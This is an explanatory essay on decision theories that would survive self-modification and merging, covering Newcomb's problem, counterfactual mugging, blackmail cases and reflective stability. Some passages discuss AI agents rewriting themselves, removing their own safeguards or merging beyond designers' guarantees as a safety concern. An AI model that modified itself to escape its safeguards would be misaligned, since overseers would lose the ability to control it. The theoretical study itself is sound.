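# Decision procedures that survive self-modification and merging

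## What does it mean for a decision procedure to survive self-modification and merging?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Most textbook problems assume that the agent's way of choosing is fixed. That assumption fails for a program that can edit its own code, or for two programs that can build a third and hand it everything they own. Such agents also have to choose how they will make future decisions. Since about 2008, a number of theorists, most of them interested in artificial intelligence and many of them writing on mailing lists and forums, have judged decision theories by whether an agent that follows the theory would keep following it if it could rewrite itself, and whether two such agents that combined into one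 would form an agent that follows it too.

### Beliefs, goals and lotteries

A decision procedure is the rule by which an agent turns its beliefs, goals and observations into a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat this rule as a mathematical function. Two machines built quite differently can run the same procedure, much as two makes of calculator can compute the same sum, so it makes sense to ask whether an agent still has its old procedure after a rewrite.

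An agent's beliefs are represented as probabilities, and its prior is the probabilities it assigns before it observes anything. In most theories, the agent revises these as it makes observations, giving zero probability to whatever an observation rules out. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, someone who may wake to rain or sun, and who can take an umbrella or leave it at home, has four policies to choose from, but takes only one action on any given morning.

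A utility function represents an agent's goals by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an agent's utilities for $0, $40 and $100 are 0, 6 and 10. It can have $40 for certain (lottery A) or toss a fair coin for $100 (lottery B). A is worth 6 and B is worth ½ × 10 = 5, so it takes A. Now suppose another fair coin is tossed first. On heads the agent gets whichever of A and B it picked; on tails it gets a third lottery C, such as a certain $100. The package containing A is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8, and the package containing B is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 10 = 7.5. The agent still prefers A, and would do so whatever C was, because C adds the same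 amount to both packages.

The independence axiom makes this a general condition. Mixing the same third lottery, at the same probability, into two options must never change which one the agent prefers. Independence is one of four axioms in a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. The other three are that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, and that its preferences respond smoothly to probabilities. An agent that meets all four behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), which argues for dropping independence, points out that this axiom forces preferences to be linear in probabilities. It also notes that the utility numbers have no natural scale, so doubling them all or adding seven to each leaves the agent's choices unchanged. This becomes a problem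 when two agents want to average their utilities, because the result depends on the scale chosen for each.

### Three theories and two problems

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best according to the agent's present beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes CDT as distinctive in treating the dependence of outcomes on acts as causal rather than merely evidential.

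Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that the agent would most like to learn it had chosen, given its current beliefs. EDT can therefore rate an act higher or lower because of what the act is evidence for, even if the act doesn't cause it.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent following UDT responds to an observation in whatever way is best according to its prior, without first discarding the possibilities that the observation rules out. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe this as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to do.

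The theories agree on most everyday decisions. They disagree when something predicts what the agent will do, and two problems of that kind recur throughout the literature on self-modification.

Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969), involves two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected you to leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one.

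Here money stands for utility. EDT evaluates each act by what it would indicate about the opaque box. Taking one box suggests a 99% chance of a million, worth $990,000, while taking both suggests a 1% chance of a million plus the sure thousand, worth $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. CDT holds the contents fixed. Whatever probability *q* you give to the opaque box being full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so CDT recommends taking both.

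Counterfactual mugging is due to Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. In the version now common, Omega, an honest being that predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $10. On tails, Omega gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads, and nothing if you would have refused. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is standing there asking for the money. (The original had larger sums, $100 and $10,000, and the sides of the coin the other way round.)

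Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10. Nesov's setup rules out the obvious ways to reconcile these evaluations. You had not heard of the game before the coin landed, so you could not have signed a contract to pay, and you will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying would not help you. In the usual statement of the problem, CDT and EDT agents refuse because their beliefs now include "heads", while UDT agents pay.

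### Closure

Mathematicians call a class closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always yields another member. The even numbers are closed under addition, but the odd numbers are not, since 3 + 5 = 8. Here the members are agents with a given kind of decision procedure, and the operations are self-modification and merging.

Unlike addition, self-modification and merging involve a choice by the agents. A robot with a soldering iron can physically turn itself into almost anything, so hardly any class of agents would be closed if every possible rewrite counted. A class is therefore closed under self-modification if every replacement its members would approve also belongs to the class. The usual condition for merging is looser. Agents of the kind must always be able to find *some* merger that all of them accept and that produces an agent of the same kind, though they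 may well also accept other mergers that produce a different kind.

How demanding these tests are depends largely on how the class of agents is defined. The class of all agents is trivially closed under both self-modification and merging. The class of agents that care only about making paperclips (the field's stock example of a single-minded goal) passes the merging test almost as easily, because two such agents with the same beliefs have nothing to disagree about. Merging becomes a serious test when the class includes agents with different goals or different beliefs. Expected-utility maximisers, whatever they value, are the class that has received the most attention.

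### How strongly must an agent hold to its procedure?

"Would it go on following the theory?" can mean several things, and the differences matter for reading the theorems. The weakest meaning is that the agent would approve some replacement of its own kind, which is usually called reflective consistency. Reflective stability is stronger and requires that the agent approve *only* replacements of its own kind. Closure under self-modification amounts to reflective stability.

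Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability with the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes one that values paperclips and has its level set at 9, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. If this agent can build a successor, it will accept another satisficer that it expects to reach 9, so satisficing is reflectively consistent. But a maximiser of the same utility function should get at least as much as that satisficer, so the agent may approve a maximiser instead, which means that satisficing is not reflectively stable. Maximising paperclips ordinarily is reflectively stable, because a paperclip maximiser would expect a successor with any other aim to make fewer paperclips and would turn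 it down.

Armstrong went further and argued that a satisficer has a positive reason to convert. If its plan for reaching 9 is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it is easier to become a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the plan. A commenter objected that a satisficer which already expects to reach its level has no incentive to convert. That seems right, but such an agent finds staying and converting equally acceptable, so whether it converts depends on how it breaks ties.

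Recent theorems use a standard that this contented satisficer would meet. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self when given the opportunity. The claim always concerns a stated range of possible modifications. A property "tiles" when this trust holds all along the chain of successors, so that the property repeats from each agent to the next. Their results show that an agent of a certain type, under certain assumptions, does not *strictly* prefer any modification of itself, so indifference is enough. This is weaker than reflective stability, because an indifferent agent has no reason either to change or to stay the same. An indifferent maximiser would stay as it is if rewriting itself had even a slight drawback, but would rewrite itself for even a slight side benefit.

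A satisficer may strictly prefer to rewrite itself as a maximiser, rather than being indifferent. A commenter on Armstrong's post, BruceyB, imagined Sally the Satisficer, whose level is 9 paperclips, on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines, 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, because it meets her level. Her expectation before the toss is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her level. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, and her expectation would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it. Only the rewrite is acceptable to her, so she strictly prefers it. Another commenter observed that an updateless Sally would not need to rewrite herself, because she would settle on the policy "decline the 9, take the 10" before the toss and then carry it out.

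Part of the dispute under Armstrong's post was over the meaning of "satisficer". Some readers took it to mean an agent that maximises a capped utility function, one that counts paperclips up to nine and ignores the rest. That agent is already a maximiser, so the puzzle about converting into one does not arise. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected number is 10, whereas the capped maximiser would much rather have nine paperclips for certain. From here on, "satisficer" means Armstrong's kind, which has a threshold on expected utility.

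The satisficer is a contrived design that few people defend as a theory of rational choice. The self-modification test is more interesting because CDT also fails it in Newcomb's problem, as Demski and colleagues note.

### Merging

The idea that agents might merge instead of trading comes from Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list in July of that year. Dai began with companies. Two firms that want to cooperate can trade, but then they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds one that firms can never eliminate, the agency cost of making sure that the people who run the joint firm act in its owners' interests.

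For two AIs, merging means something like building a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Dai thought this might well be cheaper than trade. Trade between AIs would carry the same costs as before, whereas the only agency cost of a merger would be that of each party checking, while the new AI is being built, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If so, Dai suggested, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

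A merger, in the sense that matters for closure, is any case in which two or more agents jointly build a new agent and give it their resources. They can write any decision procedure into it, so it need not maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Each agent will agree only if it expects the new agent to serve its goals at least as well as it could by itself. Dai reported in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (September 2008) that this condition can rule out every merger into an expected-utility maximiser while still allowing mergers of other kinds.

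### Why a designer would want both properties

Demski and Garrabrant point out that any real agent is made of the same sort of parts as the world around it. If it can alter the world, it can alter itself or build something cleverer to take over its work. A designer who has shown that an AI avoids some kind of harm has therefore shown it only for the AI as first built. Demski and colleagues conclude that the designer must also ensure the system will have no motive to remove its own safeguards. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* adds that an agent whose preferred choice changes between planning and acting has an incentive to modify itself, and that such modification is itself risky.

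It is less clear how urgent this is for present systems. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) examines whether an AI's good aims must be reflectively stable before people can safely delegate useful intellectual work to it. In preliminary tests on the language models of the time, larger and more capable models had less stable preferences, which the paper treats as a warning about later models.

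Stability is desirable only if the agent's decision procedure and goals are worth keeping. A paperclip maximiser, for example, is very stable, but everyone else would be better off if it were not.

The case for closure under merging is similar, but lacking it has a further drawback. Suppose a designer builds agents of a kind that is not closed under merging. Sooner or later, two of them will meet in circumstances where every merger they would both accept produces an agent of another kind. If they merge, the designer's guarantees about the original kind won't cover the new agent, which now holds all their resources. If the designer has forbidden such mergers, the two must trade or fight instead, and they lose whatever they would have gained by merging.

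## Which familiar decision theories would choose to replace themselves?

A CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has left. Suppose the agent learns of the game a day early, before the predictor has examined the agent, and can rewrite itself overnight. If it becomes an agent that takes only the opaque box, the predictor will probably foresee this and put the million there, so the agent can expect $990,000. If it stays as it is, the predictor will fill the opaque box only by mistake, and the agent can expect $11,000.

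These are the figures that EDT uses during the game. Here they also measure causal effects, because the rewrite comes before the prediction and helps cause it. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, and the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. After the prediction, a rewrite can't change what is in the box and would only lose the agent $1,000, so CDT recommends against it.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) uses this willingness to be bound as a test that separates Newcomb's problem from another that philosophers often treat as having the same structure. In the second problem, a gene makes people fond of chewing gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself offers slight protection. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, but CDT recommends it. A CDT agent would decline a chance to swear off gum in advance, because doing so wouldn't change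 its genes, and it wants to bind itself only when something in the world will respond to the binding.

A CDT agent may pay to bind itself and then pay again to escape. In an example from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, the predictor calls at 7:30. At 7:00 the agent pays $100 for an assistant to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot it if it takes the transparent box. At 8:00, if it unexpectedly gets the chance, it pays another $100 to send the assistant away, even though it believes the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. The agent has the same goals at both times, but at 7:00 it would rather leave the 8:00 decision to some other procedure.

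### What CDT turns into

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) showed in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a CDT agent would not modify itself into an agent that does well whenever something predicts it.

Suppose a CDT agent can replace itself with any program at time *t*. It chooses the program whose later actions, across all the situations it might meet, have the best consequences according to the agent's causal picture at *t*. If it remained an ordinary CDT agent, it would form a new causal picture at every decision and treat whatever had happened by then as beyond its influence. The agent can see at *t* that these later pictures would lead it to act in ways that are worse by its current picture, so it installs a program that keeps using the current one forever. Theorists often call the result "son-of-CDT".

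Suppose the agent makes this change on a Tuesday. A predictor scans it on Wednesday, fills the boxes on Thursday and presents them on Friday. On Friday the successor still evaluates its options using the causal model from Tuesday, in which the scan is yet to happen and depends on the program the agent chooses. It therefore takes one box, and its expected winnings are $990,000.

Suppose another predictor copied the agent's code on Monday. When the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, it reasons that nothing it installs now can change that copy, so its successor takes both boxes, just as CDT would. The predictor can work out from Monday's code that the agent will rewrite itself this way and take both boxes. It will probably leave the opaque box empty, even if it doesn't set up the boxes until Thursday.

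The date of the reading is only a rough guide, because the rewrite has to alter what the predictor examines. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions a predictor that works from the agent's DNA at birth. Later commitments have no effect on that prediction, so a CDT agent that rewrote itself at twenty would still two-box against this predictor, even if the predictor first looked at the DNA ten years later.

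The derivation also assumes fairness, meaning that agents' rewards depend on what they do and not on how they compute it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards exactly those agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A CDT agent that expected to meet enough such predictors would modify itself to follow the alphabetical rule.

If the world is fair in this sense, the successor should have no reason to rewrite itself again, because it already does whatever is best by Tuesday's picture and would judge any further replacement by the same picture.

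### Copies and blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the importance of timing with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. In their version, a CDT agent plays against an exact copy of itself:

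- At time 1 the agent can modify itself.
- At time 2 someone copies it.
- At time 3 each copy can modify itself.
- At time 4 the copies play.

At time 1, CDT recommends becoming an agent that cooperates. The copy will inherit the change, so both will cooperate and the agent will get 2. Without the change, both would defect and the agent would get 1.

If the agent misses this chance, each copy at time 3 treats the other's behaviour as causally separate from its own. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Becoming a cooperator therefore seems to leave a copy exactly 1 worse off, whatever *p* is, so both copies decline to change and each gets 1. But they run identical code in identical circumstances, so if either had changed, the other would have too.

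An adversary can exploit this blind spot. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem, a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and can modify itself before the researcher decides.

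The researcher would never blackmail an AI that could be relied on to make itself refuse. But a CDT agent treats the behaviour of the researcher's copy of its code as independent of what it does now. If the copy's behaviour leads the researcher to release the virus, an AI that has bound itself to refuse loses $150 million, while one that can still pay loses $100 million. If the researcher doesn't release it, the binding makes no difference. So the agent leaves itself able to pay, and the researcher, who can foresee this, releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent sure of being blackmailed might spend $49 million to avoid having the refusal installed.

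Son-of-CDT also pays the blackmailer if the researcher's copy was made before the rewrite. The successor is not CDT, because it one-boxes against Wednesday's predictor even when the boxes are in front of it. It is not UDT either, because UDT treats all runs of the same algorithm as giving the same output, regardless of when the copies were made. A UDT agent also one-boxes against Monday's predictor, cooperates with its copy at time 3, and refuses to pay the blackmailer.

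### Evidential and timeless decision theory

EDT already recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with an exact copy, so neither case gives an EDT agent a motive to change its decision theory. It can have a motive to change when it expects to learn something before it acts.

In counterfactual mugging, an EDT agent would spend up to $45 before the coin lands to bind itself to pay on heads, because a policy of paying is worth that much on average. If it has not bound itself, it refuses to pay once it sees heads.

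The agent gets no warning of the game, so if it thinks it may meet games of this sort, it has to bind itself in advance to a general policy for them. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, makes the argument this way, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. An agent that expected no such games would have no reason to change.

EDT agents would also bind themselves in some cases where CDT agents need no binding. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an AI investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts how the investor would react to a letter asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. The letter explains all of this.

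An EDT agent that has received the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether the scandal exists. Before any letter arrives, an agent that would pay can expect to lose $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses only the $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal, an average of $0.6 million. An EDT agent that knew about the scheme in advance would therefore bind itself to refuse, while a CDT agent would refuse without needing to bind itself.

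An agent can also modify itself more crudely, by removing a sensor. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full. An EDT agent that sees the million compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes, so it will usually find the second box empty. They point out that such an agent would pay to be blindfolded before it sees the boxes.

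Soares and Fallenstein state that EDT is unstable for much the same reasons as CDT, but they don't work out what it becomes. The same derivation suggests that an EDT agent would rewrite itself into one that always judges its actions by the evidence it had when it modified itself. The new agent would one-box even against Monday's predictor, because on Tuesday the original agent would treat its choice of program as evidence of what that predictor had predicted. It would pay in counterfactual mugging if the coin landed after the rewrite, but not if it had already seen heads before the rewrite.

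Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky developed at about the same time as Dai's UDT, repairs CDT's causal model by representing a decision as the output of an abstract computation. A predictor or a copy may also be running that computation, so changing the output also changes the prediction. A TDT agent therefore one-boxes without first binding itself. The 2010 paper argues that CDT and EDT agents able to modify themselves would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. For CDT agents, Soares and Fallenstein's finding implies that this class includes only problems in which the prediction has not yet been made.

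In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky estimated that TDT gives reflectively consistent answers to 95% of the Newcomb-like problems in the literature. It gets counterfactual mugging wrong. A TDT agent discards the possibilities that an observation rules out before it compares its options, so it refuses to pay after the coin lands heads, even though it would have bound itself to pay before the toss. Yudkowsky acknowledged at the time that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer and that he had no general theory that produced it. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* offered such a theory later that year by leaving out the explicit updating step.

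### Does functional decision theory endorse itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a later theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent asks which output of its own decision function would lead to the best outcome. In the version they prefer, that output is a whole policy. They claim that FDT is, "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems".

They support this with an argument from cases. In one, a blackmailer has started a program that will publish secrets damaging to both sides, costing each $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. The blackmailer predicts perfectly and starts the program only against victims who will pay. An FDT agent that somehow found itself holding the blackmail letter would not want to switch temporarily to CDT and pay, because it reasons that if its decision function gave in to such letters, it would receive them. It has the same reason to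 refuse when it reads the letter as it has to want in advance to be an agent that refuses, so binding itself beforehand would add nothing.

FDT still recommends refusing even if the blackmailer's predictions are occasionally wrong. If the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. FDT recommends paying once the error rate rises above 0.1%, and an FDT agent planning ahead would make the same choice.

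This is a good reason to expect stability, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer it as a proof. A proof would need a precise account of fairness, which they say they lack. Some fairness condition is necessary, because a mind reader who gave $1,000,000 to every follower of EDT would give an FDT agent a good reason to switch to EDT. Under their informal definition, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it. But they also describe a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a certain copy of an FDT agent. The FDT agent always loses this game, even though the outcome depends only on behaviour.

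A proof would also need a rule for working out what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, even though a different output is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Without such an account, the claim that an FDT agent would never prefer another procedure has an exact meaning only in cases where everyone agrees on what would follow.

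### Can different beliefs stabilise CDT?

Uncertainty about being a simulation may remove much of a CDT agent's reason to replace its decision theory. A predictor might work by simulating you, in which case you can't be sure whether you are the real player or the simulation. Taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million if you are the simulation, and loses you $1,000 if you are the real player. With equal credence in each, one-boxing is better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it without any modification.

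To see how far this idea extends, Cooper and colleagues compare what CDT recommends with the policy that is best *ex ante*, meaning the one with the highest expected utility before the problem begins. They count all the ways the world varies with the agent's policy, including those the agent doesn't cause. CDT's own *ex ante* recommendation would depend on when it was made, as the DNA example shows.

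Their main result concerns problems in which predictors or twins respond to the agent's policy, including any randomising the agent does. It assumes that these responses are differentiable, so that a slight shift in the agent's probabilities shifts theirs smoothly, and that everyone's choices are independent of one another once their policies are fixed. Cooper and colleagues give a rule for how strongly the agent should believe that it occupies each position in the problem, including the positions of those who respond to it. The rule gives more weight to positions that come up more often and that respond more strongly to the agent. They prove that a CDT agent with these beliefs can endorse every *ex ante* best policy, meaning that if it expects to follow the policy, it has no causal reason to deviate.

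The agent may also be able to endorse worse policies. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that stops her forming memories, decides twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora's chance of cooperating rises smoothly with Dorothea's. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which gives her an expected utility of about 2.19. CDT endorses that policy, but it also endorses always defecting, which gives about 2.08, and cooperating with probability about 0.36, which gives about 1.68, the lowest of any policy. If Dorothea expected to settle on one of the worse policies, she would still gain by binding herself to the best one, provided she could do so early enough to influence her twin.

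Both conditions are needed. Responses can be discontinuous, for example when a predictor rewards only agents that are completely certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with discontinuous responses, there is a problem with a single *ex ante* best policy that CDT cannot endorse under any reasonable assignment of such beliefs. A reasonable assignment requires the agent to give some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, to believe that its choice makes that copy more likely to act the same way, and to give no credence to being in a situation that cannot arise.

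## Is it a fault in a theory of choice that it would replace itself?

A CDT agent that can modify itself and expects a predictor to examine it will rewrite itself to take one box. Theorists disagree about whether this counts against CDT.

The case that it is a fault is that a theory of choice should tell an agent what to do in any decision it faces, and an agent that can rewrite itself has to decide which theory to follow. CDT recommends that such an agent stop following CDT. Demski and colleagues call a theory that recommends switching to another one inconsistent in some sense, and they treat self-trust as a condition of rationality in general as well as a safety property of AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as a merit of FDT that its followers never need to bind themselves.

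CDT recommends the rewrite on Tuesday, before the predictor's scan, and taking both boxes on Friday. This inconsistency is not a logical contradiction, because each recommendation is best given the causal facts of its day. Awkwardly, though, an agent that follows the advice on Tuesday ensures that it will act irrationally on Friday by CDT's standard.

### Rules that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the question in 1982. He observed that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so one can apply a decision rule to that choice and see whether the rule picks itself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turned this idea into an exact test. A strategy, in this test, is a plan that assigns an act to every possible combination of beliefs, utilities and options. For an agent with given beliefs and utilities, a decision rule is self-recommending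 if the strategy its followers carry out is among those the rule rates highest. A tie for first place is enough, so self-recommendation is closer to reflective consistency than to reflective stability.

Meacham sets aside three kinds of agent for whom even a good rule could fail the test. Someone who has seen a coin land heads but expects to forget it before betting would rather be a person who always bets on heads than one who bets sensibly on worse information. Someone who values happiness now but expects to care only about money later would rather not leave later choices to the rule. An alcoholic may rate "go to the bar and don't drink" as the best strategy while expecting to give in once there. The test therefore applies only to agents who expect to learn from evidence in the normal way, keep their present values and stick to the rule.

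EDT and CDT still fail this test. EDT fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where its followers take both boxes. People who always leave the thousand behind usually get a million, so their strategy is better than EDT's by EDT's own standard.

For CDT, Meacham uses a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. The pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to her, or 1 in total. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, a loss of 10. Accepting any one piece doesn't change whether she accepts infinitely many, so she gains by accepting it whatever she does about the others. Following CDT, she therefore accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A rule that made her stop after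 a hundred pieces would leave her with almost 1, so by CDT's own standard, she would do better to follow that rule than CDT.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that the ability to bind yourself is useful, and that a theory is not at fault if its followers do badly only because they lack it. If Eve could commit herself at the start, she could follow CDT and settle on a finite number of pieces. A self-modifying agent can bind itself, so on their view its readiness to rewrite itself shows that CDT is working properly.

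Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem. Eve would do well if she could bind herself, or if she were omniscient, but neither fact excuses bad advice in the problem she actually has. The excuse would work if every rule led to disaster without binding, but some rules don't. One is what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, on which an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the outset, given its initial beliefs and utilities. This is very close to the updateless theory that Dai had posted on a forum the year before. Meacham acknowledges that cohesive decision theory also has odd results, such as sending the alcoholic to the bar.

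A theory can also recommend itself and still leave its followers poor. When the prediction is made before the agent is born, as in another of Meacham's cases, CDT rates no strategy above its own, but its followers still usually get $1,000.

### An account of rational acts, or a rule to install?

Defenders of CDT can also deny that they ever proposed installing it in an agent. They can treat it as a criterion for what makes an act rational, rather than as a decision procedure that an agent runs to reach its choices. By this criterion, an act is rational if no alternative has better expected effects. Rewriting yourself before the predictor arrives meets the criterion, and so does building a one-boxing robot. Someone who accepts CDT as a criterion can therefore consistently advise against installing it in any machine that predictors may examine.

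The same pattern occurs in moral philosophy. A utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. If people who calculate welfare all day make mistakes and alienate their friends, then by the utilitarian's own standard they should live by simpler rules. Philosophers call such a theory self-effacing, and few think this alone shows it is false.

The comparison with utilitarianism is imperfect. Utilitarians need simpler rules largely because people calculate badly, whereas a CDT agent with unlimited intelligence would still rewrite itself. Its successor would also treat predictions differently depending on whether they were made before or after the rewrite, which is hard to defend as a principle of rationality. Yudkowsky and Soares put FDT forward as a normative principle for action, so they mean it to compete with CDT as a criterion too.

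Two attractive conditions on a theory of choice conflict in counterfactual mugging. The first is that a rational agent never takes an option it knows will leave it worse off than another would, and the second is that a correct theory never recommends its own replacement. No theory that rates plans by their expected value can meet both in this case. A theory that forbids known losses must recommend refusing to pay after heads, yet before the toss it recommends becoming an agent that pays. A defender of CDT can keep the ban on known losses and give up the requirement that a theory endorse itself. An opponent will answer that a general policy of never making things worse itself makes things worse. Each side relies on its view of which condition seems more central to rationality, and it is hard to see what else could settle the dispute.

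Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the dispute as one about experimental design. On this view, decision theorists should work like researchers testing a drug, who vary the treatment, control for everything else and record the effect. In Newcomb's problem, they could vary the act while the prediction stays fixed, in which case people who take both boxes get $1,000 more. They could instead vary the subject's decision theory, which changes the prediction, and users of one-boxing theories then tend to get $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so someone who cares only about causes can favour either.

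The choice of experiment also determines how to judge self-replacement. If a theory of rationality should assess acts, self-replacement is just another act, and CDT assesses it correctly. If it should assess whole theories, CDT fails by its own causal standard. Greene defends testing whole theories and names several forerunners, including Meacham and the philosopher David Gauthier. In 1986 Gauthier proposed that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other.

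### Paid to change

Suppose a billionaire offers you a million dollars to take a pill that will make you believe seven is an even number. Taking the pill may be rational even though the belief is false. A large enough reward can make it rational to turn yourself into almost anything, so the fact that a CDT agent would change itself is little evidence about whether CDT is correct.

The analogy is weaker for choices than for beliefs. The billionaire's money has no bearing on whether seven is even, but a theory of choice is about getting what you want, so the results of a way of choosing have some bearing on its merits. Still, the argument from self-modification needs a restriction. One option is to count only changes that bring benefits across a wide range of situations. This would exclude choosing in alphabetical order, which helps only where someone has decided to reward it, but allow keeping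 commitments, which helps in many situations where other people anticipate what you will do.

Opponents of CDT can also make a case against it that doesn't depend on whether self-replacement is a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares open their case for FDT with a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who reason identically. CDT recommends defecting, but if the twins are exact, deterministic copies with the same inputs, they must either both cooperate or both defect. Nobody in this example rewards the twins for how they think, and the reason to cooperate doesn't depend on what they would have wanted to commit to earlier.

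### Is Newcomb's problem fair?

A mind reader could fine the followers of any theory, so supporters of the self-modification test restrict it to fair problems. In an example from Demski and colleagues, punishing agents for walking east is fair, because they can walk another way, but punishing them for being written in C++ is unfair.

Many causal decision theorists consider Newcomb's predictor unfair, saying that one-boxers get rich because the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham thinks this reply shows only that CDT is consistent, since an evidential theorist can insist that it is rational to act in a way that reliably brings such a reward. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of unfairness by saying that "Newcomb's predictor doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers." Any agent that predictably leaves the thousand behind can expect the million, whatever its reasons.

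Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review that grew out of a referee's report, objects that this notion of fairness begs the question. It requires the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour. If "depend" means that the behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would have been different had the agent acted differently, causal theorists will say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control, so the problem isn't fair. Schwarz tentatively allows for a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but considers that reading tailored to FDT.

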